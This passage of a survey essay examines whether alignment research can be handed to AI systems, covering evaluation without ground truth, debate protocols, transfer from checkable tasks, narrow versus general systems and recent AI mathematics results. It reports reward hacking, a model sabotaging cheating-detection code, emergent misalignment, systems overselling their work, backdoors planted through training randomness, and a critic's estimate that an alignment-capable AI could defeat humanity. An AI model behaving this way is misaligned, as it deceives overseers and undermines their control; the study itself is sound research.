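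Rare and unknown failures have no comparable score. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the failures of a new AI system from those of earlier ones, which provide examples with known outcomes. This could help with failures that develop gradually, but it would help less with scheming if the earlier systems had never schemed.

Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers could still score these, but each result would take so long that the agents could try far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, which usually have quicker feedback.

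The overall safety assessment has no score either. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing some of the skills it requires. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a completed research project and compare its continuation with what people did. They could also test whether agents make accurate predictions about events that depend on each other, the skill needed to combine studies that share assumptions. Both tests have known outcomes, but the outcome of a completed alignment project is often a conclusion that other researchers accept, and an agent that reproduced it would also reproduce any mistake in it.

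Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. This seems right for the problems their agents worked on. People still have to decide which failures to test for and whether a test captures them, and there is no benchmark for scoring those decisions.

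## Whether people can judge alignment research that no test settles

Some alignment research has neither a checker nor a score. Researchers have to decide what counts as deception, what to measure as a sign of it, and which threat models (accounts of how a system could come to do harm) to take seriously. If an AI system made these choices for them, they would have to judge its reasons themselves. That works only if people can recognise good research that they could not have produced.

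### Evaluation and generation

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that people can judge alignment research that no test settles, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. People could therefore leave most of the research to an AI system and spend their time judging the results.

His evidence comes mostly from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Wei similarly points out that a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes little time.

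The closest of Leike's examples to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate, but NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee rejects almost half of what the other accepts. The committees agreed on 94% of the most highly rated papers, but agreement doesn't show that the reviewers were right.

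Leike also gives counterexamples. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether scrambled data contains one. When he used the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience pointed out that anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. So the difficulty of checking depends partly on how people set up the task.

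In computer science, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. Someone who orders a program that stops can avoid this difficulty by accepting only programs that obviously stop. People could likewise reject alignment research they can't follow, provided that alignment has a solution they can follow.

Other work is hard to check until someone points out a flaw. A reviewer may read a large program for weeks without finding a security hole. Once a colleague identifies the hole, the reviewer can usually confirm it quickly, sometimes by exploiting it.

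| Work to be judged | Checking it without help | Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| A completed Sudoku | Easy | Easy |
| The security of a large program | Hard | Usually easy |
| A fridge's fit with the buyer's long-term values | Hard | Easy for a noisy motor, but hard if the buyer is unsure what matters |
| A list of threat models for a new AI system | Hard | Easy if the missing threat is obvious once stated, but hard if experts disagree about whether it is real |

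### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) expects delegation to fail mainly because of the people delegating. He compares them to the client in a comic video who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request is impossible or to tell a real expert from a confident fraud, so making the AI a better expert would not fix the problem.

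In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a simple language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the boss trusts the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one, and people cannot correct mistakes by trying again if nobody notices them.

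In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the same reasoning to household goods. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his home, he would usually find faults he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He also considers an app developer who outsources some of the code. Formal verification could in principle show that the code does what the developer wants, but stating what the developer wants would take at least as much work as writing the code.

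One reply is that Leike claimed only that evaluation is easier than generation, not that it is easy. On this view, a hidden fault in a fridge is a counterexample only if building a better fridge is easier than finding the fault. Leike also argues that if people couldn't judge alignment research, someone who solved alignment by hand couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution. A reader of Wentworth's 2023 essay makes much the same point, but thinks delegation would be reasonable only if people moved slowly and had strong protections against deception, which don't yet exist.

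These replies show that delegation could save a lot of effort, but not that it would be safe. A reviewer could work a hundred times faster than the researcher and still miss a serious error. Leike acknowledges that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to evaluate. He mentions that a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this attack would probably approve the training code. Wentworth thinks there is a significant probability that people could successfully hand over most alignment work, but he doesn't expect this kind of delegation to work in general.

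### Empirical, formal and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. Empirical research makes predictions that experiments can test. Formal research consists of mathematics and logic, which people judge fairly reliably even without a proof checker. People can't check conceptual research in either of these ways before they need to rely on it, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the long-term future and some political debates, all areas where disagreements tend to persist.

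Much alignment research is empirical in this sense. Carlsmith thinks it has advantages over biology, because researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine or alter any part of a model. But developing threat models, defining concepts such as agency, and planning overall strategy are often conceptual.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by how much insight it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

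A critic replied that ordinary science relies on conceptual thinking more than this suggests. The critic had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals after releasing them, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both measurements. But the critic suspected that the shorter figure was really the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, and that the researchers had mistaken this for reabsorption. Carlsmith agreed that noticing such a mistake takes conceptual thinking, but he considers the research empirical because scientists can test the explanation once someone suggests it.

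### Using checkable research to improve judgement

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, with help from formal methods, and then using the automated empirical research to make conceptual research safe to automate. He aims for an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that building this system requires mostly empirical work of the kind researchers already do, though he accepts that judging whether the system is safe is partly conceptual.

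The automated researchers would run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating research. Carlsmith suggests several:

- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, then try to use the system to reproduce the results.
- Researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find people who can't detect them. They then test whether AI assistance helps those people.
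- AI systems forecast events that happened after their training data ends, so that researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened.
- Researchers build a simulated civilisation, have AI systems predict its future, and run it forward to see whether they were right.

People can also judge research by how it was produced. A reader who doesn't understand a string theory textbook may still trust it because professors wrote it and reviewers checked it. Automated researchers could study how AI systems behave in a wide range of situations and develop better tools for understanding how those systems work internally. If the researchers learned enough about when a system does honest, careful work, people might reasonably trust its answers to questions they couldn't judge themselves.

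This is a good plan for improving evaluation, and it doesn't require anyone to solve the conceptual problems first. But most of the proposed experiments need a known answer, or at least agreement among experts. Someone would still have to decide whether a method that helps physicists with string theory would also help people judge a new threat model, and that decision is partly conceptual. Carlsmith acknowledges that suitable experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, and suggests starting with narrow questions on which philosophers mostly agree.

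### When an AI finds nothing wrong

The critic who raised the nerve-cell example also asked how anyone could tell whether an AI system's analysis was missing an important idea. People can usually check whether a gap the system reports is real, but they have no similar way to check a report that nothing is missing. The critic had already encountered this problem with language models, which sometimes praised a theory without mentioning that it rested on a basic confusion.

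Fixing each reported flaw and asking again doesn't solve this. The process ends when the system reports no more flaws, which could mean that the work is sound or that the system can't detect the remaining flaws.

Carlsmith replied that, if the system isn't scheming, this resembles the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in other fields. A company that asks for a better network design can test the designs, but it can't be sure that the system hasn't overlooked a better one. He therefore didn't think this was a reason to expect alignment to be harder to automate than other research. The critic roughly agreed, since companies will want AI systems that are good at conceptual thinking for ordinary science too. But the critic thought that nobody yet knew which methods would produce them.

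Carlsmith's reply is convincing about whether companies will try to solve the problem, but less reassuring about the consequences of failure. A developer that never hears about a threat may release a dangerous model, which is worse than the slower model that results from missing a better network design.

A more modest standard would be for AI systems to miss important ideas no more often than human researchers do. People could estimate whether they meet it by giving both the same flawed arguments and counting the flaws each overlooks, but the comparison would cover only the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to include.

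### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed at OpenAI in 2018, is an attempt to get AI systems to point out each other's flaws. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which was more truthful and useful. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

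The judge has to check only a small part of the argument. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level contains a million claims. If the original claim is false but follows logically from the ten below it, at least one of the ten must be false. The honest debater picks a false one, and the other debater has to defend it with ten more. After six rounds, the judge examines one of the million claims.

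Irving and his co-authors analysed an ideal version of debate using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can do only a fairly short calculation can check the solution to any problem in the class NP, which includes Sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is almost certainly much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. It includes some questions about whether a player can force a win in a board game. To settle one, the debaters play out one line of the game, and the judge only has to see who won.

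This result shows that an honest debater can defeat a liar before a judge who knows much less than either of them. But it assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw in the liar's argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that this assumption fails when a dishonest debater makes an argument so long that neither side knows where the flaw is. They called these obfuscated arguments.

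Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The honest debater can quickly show with a standard test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors in half and claims that neither half contains one. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which and has to guess. Narrowing the range to a single number that the judge can check takes about 1,000 correct guesses in a row. In this case, the honest debater could explain the test to the judge instead, but an argument about whether an AI system is safe may have no such shortcut.

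### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate designed to avoid this problem. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

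The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, the estimator can give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. The prover gains very little by challenging any of these estimates, because it can't give a better one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the conclusion.

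Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main condition is stability, which means the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The 1,000-step argument fails this condition. Raising each step's chance of being right from 99.9% to 99.95% would raise the whole argument's chance from 37% to 61%, and no judge could reliably tell 99.9% from 99.95%. The method is therefore most useful for claims that have a stable argument for them, and nobody knows how many important claims about alignment have one.

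### Experiments with debate

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more.

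These are large improvements, but the debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some access to the ground truth. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks with weaker language models as judges. Judges did better with a debate than with a single AI system arguing for an assigned answer. They also did clearly better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Alignment researchers mainly need help with difficult reasoning about evidence that everyone can see, and these experiments provide less support for using debate there.

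Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, doubt that debate would work for an overall safety assessment. Even when the assessment is broken into parts, some still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the next AI system. Existing methods assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts may disagree. Debate is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues consider an open question.

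Even if judges got every part right, they would still have to combine the results. This is simple when the conclusion follows logically from the parts, but not when the parts are probabilities whose errors are correlated. Prover-estimator debate uses probabilities, but a year after it appeared, Bowkis and colleagues wrote that existing methods still had no satisfactory way to handle these correlations.

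One proposal is to reduce the amount of evidence to combine. An AI agent could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. Researchers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People could then examine the few studies carefully. But the new studies would score well for preserving the original conclusions, including any that were wrong.

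### Transfer from checkable tasks

Researchers could also manage without ground truth by training AI systems on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to transfer to tasks that people can't. They could test whether skills transfer this way. Carlsmith imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. If a system trained on level 1 also does well on level 2, that is some evidence that it would do well on level 3.

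The evidence would be stronger if the levels differed only in difficulty. A harder physics problem still has a correct answer that someone could find by experiment. Choosing a threat model is a different kind of task, and good results on physics problems of any difficulty might reveal little about it.

There are some signs that what AI systems learn from tasks people can check helps them with tasks that are harder to check. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that leading AI systems were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, even though philosophy has few answers to train on. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, suggested in February 2026 that reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks would also make AI systems better at other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues don't count skill at writing as evidence of such transfer, since people can judge writing reliably.

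Training on checkable tasks has also had unwanted effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the model learned about the purpose of the task.

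Later that year, Anthropic found a similar effect when it trained a model on programming tasks that the model had learned to cheat on. When researchers asked the model to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. These experiments show that training on one task can change how a model behaves on very different tasks, and that the kind of change can depend on details developers might easily overlook.

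Everyday use provides weaker evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks current systems oversell their work mainly because of how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. He doesn't think the systems are deliberately sabotaging anything. If he is right, adding more hard-to-check tasks to training could make the problem worse unless the grading improves. Relying on transfer from other tasks avoids flawed grading of the hard-to-check ones, but it gives developers no direct way to correct what the system learns about them.

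Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example. People want an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but they can't easily grade such experiments, so they train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The two tasks look closely related, and learning to predict the results might teach the system in detail why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

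Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out whether a skill has transferred. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it, or they could improve people's ability to judge the uncheckable task, for instance through debate. Neither is available yet. In the meantime, Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Non-experts would evaluate an AI system's work using debate or another method, and researchers would compare their judgements with the experts' to see how often the non-experts were right. The results could show how far a method extends a person's judgement, up to the level of the best available expert.

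## Whether a system able to solve alignment would still be narrow

Even if people could say exactly what they wanted from an alignment method and could recognise a good one, a narrow system might be unable to find it. The search could require a working knowledge of how AI systems learn, how people think and how to design an experiment. A system with this knowledge would not have the safety that comes from knowing little.

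### Red cars and blue cars

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, was more hopeful than Yudkowsky in their 2021 debate. He expected AI systems to do most of the work on alignment. He thought they could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much worse at pursuing goals in it.

Yudkowsky distinguished between shallow and deep patterns for solving problems. A shallow pattern is a memorised regularity that works on cases much like those in training, while a deep one also works on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that one could test for the difference by giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. A system that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 by 18 metres would have learned multiplication only shallowly.

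Yudkowsky imagines an AI that proves the ABC conjecture. Such an AI might need only shallow patterns. People prove theorems by setting smaller goals, but in a machine, a separate search program like AlphaZero's could direct the proof, so the network might not need to pursue goals or reason about itself.

He expected science, and especially alignment research, to require deeper reasoning, for three reasons. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Scientists also make hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model it. And designing an experiment is a form of planning, because the scientist looks for a set-up whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true.

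Yudkowsky compared the difficulty of building a narrow system that can solve alignment to that of building one that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones. The skills are so similar that a system trained only on red cars could also drive blue ones. Similarly, he expected a system good enough at planning research to be close to being good at planning other things.

Ngo doubted that the abilities to do science and to seize power were so closely connected. Human brains evolved mostly to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at seizing power. He also thought people want power largely because of how they evolved, which needn't apply to an AI.

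Training could leave out other dangerous traits. Ngo imagined an agent trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might interpret the data brilliantly but lose track of its task if run for a month. Yudkowsky replied that such limits do not always hold. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then worked on passages of about 4,000.

Each also suspected the other of a bias. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easy it is to separate them. Ngo answered that people who don't know how the abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, since someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume any creature able to see could also hear.

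Neither argument shows how far the abilities can be separated in practice. Developers might have been able to build the agent Ngo imagined, but they have wanted the opposite kind. The AI agents that now raise scores on alignment tasks are general language models that can work on a project for days.

### From a hard task to a dangerous solver

The argument that solving alignment requires a dangerous system has three steps:

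1. Alignment research requires a good understanding of AI systems, people and planning.
2. A system with that understanding would be able to do serious harm.
3. It would use that ability.

The comparison with cars supports the second step but not the third. Yudkowsky said only that the system would have the skill if it ever reasoned about blue cars. Whether it does depends on its goals, and a capable system might have good goals.

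But the first two steps are enough to remove the advantage of narrowness. People would have to rely on the system's goals or on their ability to contain it, as they would with any other powerful AI.

The argument's first step may be its weakest. Yudkowsky pointed out that people prove theorems with the same reasoning they use to make hand axes and deal with one another. One commenter replied that people had to reuse those abilities because evolution never selected them for proving theorems. The human example shows that general reasoning can produce mathematics, but not that general reasoning is required.

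A narrow system can also be dangerous. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* suggests that a mathematical AI could attack widely used encryption and find unknown flaws in software. Someone could misuse the system this way even if it had no goals of its own.

Another commenter suggested training a theorem prover without any information about the physical world, so that it couldn't plan an attack. Random theorems would contain no such information, but they are very hard to prove and of little use. Theorems chosen because they interest mathematicians might reveal something about people and their world. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to save the world with a prover trained only on theorems that reveal nothing about it.

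### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that developers could get the benefits of a very capable AI by building a large collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service would have limited time and resources to do a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, and would stop once it delivered the result. Some services would help people build new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything.

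Each service in this design is narrow, although the collection is general. For alignment, one service could suggest experiments, another could write the code and a third could look for mistakes. No service would need information about the purpose of the whole project.

One objection is that a person or an AI system has to choose the tasks and combine the results, which are some of the hardest parts of alignment research to judge. People may become the bottleneck if they do this work. An AI system doing it would need the general understanding that Drexler hoped to avoid concentrating in one system.

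The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that choose their own actions will tend to outperform systems that wait for instructions, because they can decide what to look up, which calculations to run and what to learn next. A company that restricted itself to bounded services might therefore fall behind its competitors.

Developers have also found it efficient to train one general model and use it for many tasks. They can still follow part of Drexler's plan by giving each copy a small job, few permissions and no lasting memory. This limits what the copy can do, but its abilities remain general. Its safety then depends on how well the restrictions work and whether copies could work together to get around them.

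### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of limit in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would know a great deal about the world, including people, but would use that knowledge only to explain and predict. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. An ideal answer would take every theory into account, weighted by its probability:

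*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data)

The combined risk is a sum over all the theories, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there are two theories about whether an AI agent's planned action will cause serious harm. The first has a 70% chance of being true and implies a 0.1% risk of harm. The second has a 30% chance and implies a 20% risk. The combined risk is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 6.1%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1% and might let the action go ahead.

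Bengio and his colleagues want to use such a system as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated risk is too high. They also hope it could speed up science, including research on building safer AI.

Scientist AI's makers want its knowledge to be as broad as possible, so it would not be narrow in the way AlphaFold is. Its only limits would be that it has no goals and takes no actions. These limits are more promising for alignment research than AlphaFold's, because the research needs broad knowledge but may not need an AI with goals.

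But a predictor can become part of an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky objected to a similar design, an AI that describes the best plan for a hypothetical scenario. He thought a single line of code could turn this planner into an agent by giving it the real situation as its scenario. A commenter replied that people could still review the plan before acting on it, but this protects them only if they can judge the plan.

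Training might also give the predictor goals of its own. Predicting people requires predicting how they pursue their goals, and Yudkowsky argued that a system trained to predict text about such reasoning would need fully general abilities. Those abilities would make the predictor harder to keep harmless, but it wouldn't necessarily adopt the goals it predicts.

The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, and nobody could check its estimates against the outcome for a catastrophe that has never happened.

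### Whether a system could be clever enough to help but too weak to rebel

A critic of plans to automate alignment argues that any AI able to solve the problem would also be able to question why it should. Instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, so a useful researcher has to be good at reconciling competing aims. An AI doing alignment research would also spend the equivalent of many years thinking about the goals of AI systems, and the critic expects it to discover that its own goals differ from those of its makers.

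The critic estimates, very roughly, a 70% chance that any system intelligent enough to solve alignment would also be intelligent enough to defeat humanity. Even if some level of ability were high enough for research but too low for rebellion, the critic expects that companies competing to build better systems would not stop there.

Ryan Greenblatt accepts part of this argument. He doesn't think people could hand over all safety research to systems too weak to rebel, because systems trusted with all that work would, almost by definition, have the opportunity to take over. But he thinks people could get a lot of useful labour from weaker systems while keeping them under control, even if they were misaligned and knew it.

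This labour could help people align a system only just capable enough to take over the research. That might be much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman system, and the aligned system could then work on aligning its successors. Greenblatt also thinks systems at this level are reasonably likely not to scheme by default, so he rejects the assumption that the AI researcher starts out with hostile goals.

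Much of the disagreement arises because the critic and Greenblatt mean different things by alignment. The critic wants an AI that, even if it became superintelligent, would still steer the world as people would want. Greenblatt needs an AI that robustly does what people intend while it carries out safety research. His requirement is much less demanding, and the critic's argument that no weaker system can make meaningful progress is less convincing when applied to it.

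Another commenter compared alignment to digging where nobody knows what lies below the surface. If it is all sand, many workers with shovels will eventually clear it, but if there is bedrock under the sand, more shovels won't help and someone has to make a breakthrough. The AI agents that have reduced known kinds of misbehaviour show that more effort can solve at least some of the problem, but not how much of it.

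Greenblatt's plan may be a good one, but the weaker systems it relies on are general systems that people can still control, not narrow ones.

### How general models overtook specialised ones in mathematics

In 2024 AlphaProof was the leading example of a narrow system in mathematics, the field that seemed best suited to one. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean first.

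Members of the Lean community (2025) noted that OpenAI's model used no tools, including Lean, and had about as long to think as the contestants. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's core team had three researchers, who chose general-purpose techniques over specialised ones and spent two months on the final stage. Google's preparation was somewhat more specialised. *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* lists extra training on theorem-proving data, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints, but describes this as far less preparation than human contestants do.

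Written proofs had the disadvantage that people had to mark them, which became harder as the problems moved beyond school competitions. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems set by experts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Specialised systems also continued to improve. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver had sometimes solved an open research problem with a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours. In the same month, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős had posed in 1946.

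By August, OpenAI's models were producing results in several fields. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model generated the mathematical arguments, though people still helped to write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an "internal frontier model". Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* puts the total at 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland responded that people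 should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The same caution applies to how general the model is, because outsiders can't tell how much special training in mathematics it received.

### What people have checked so far

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits the company's own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

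By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the work to be correct or repairable but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae.

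A Lean proof doesn't mean that anyone understands the result. One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that this proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

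OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof two weeks later. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof.

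The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes that the result meets the terms of the official prize problem. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the people who wrote the problem specifically excluded proofs of this type, which show that a suitable mathematical object exists without establishing enough of its properties. Even in mathematics, experts can disagree about whether a valid proof proves what people wanted.

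These results weaken the case for a narrow alignment solver. Mathematical statements are precise and proofs can be checked reliably, yet general models have produced much of the most ambitious recent work in mathematics. Alignment involves people and unfamiliar situations, so it would be surprising if it needed less general ability than mathematics does.

These results don't prove that general ability is necessary. AI companies have spent far more on general models than on theorem provers, partly because they can sell general models for many other uses. The results also don't settle the dispute about red and blue cars. The leading models can prove theorems, write software and hold conversations, but their developers trained them to do all three. To test Yudkowsky's view, someone would have to train a system on mathematics alone and see which other abilities appeared.

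### Why protein structure prediction stayed specialised

Protein structure prediction, by contrast, still relies on narrow systems. In the 2024 round of CASP, the leading groups mostly built on AlphaFold 2 or AlphaFold 3, and improved their predictions by finding more related sequences and generating more candidate structures. AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecules than AlphaFold 2, but it can't hold a conversation or plan an experiment.

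In 2022, Meta introduced ESMFold, a somewhat more general method. It uses a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, so it doesn't need to search for related proteins. ESMFold is much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. On proteins from CASP14, it scored 0.68 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. ESMFold was still general only within biology, because its language model had learned from protein sequences, not ordinary text.

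The difference from mathematics probably has a lot to do with the data. A specialised network can learn directly from measured structures and evolutionary patterns, which people don't normally describe in words. Mathematicians explain their methods in writing, so a language model can learn from those explanations and combine them.

Most alignment research is closer to mathematics in this respect. Researchers read papers, write code, choose experiments and argue about the results. This range of tasks favours general systems, though it leaves open whether they would be trustworthy.

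Some parts of alignment work resemble protein structure prediction. A neural network's internal activity provides an enormous amount of numerical data, and models with planted flaws provide examples with known answers. A specialised system might learn to detect those flaws better than any general one. A general AI agent could then use that system as a tool, as it can use AlphaFold when it needs a protein's shape. But a person or a general system would still have to choose which flaws to plant and interpret the results.
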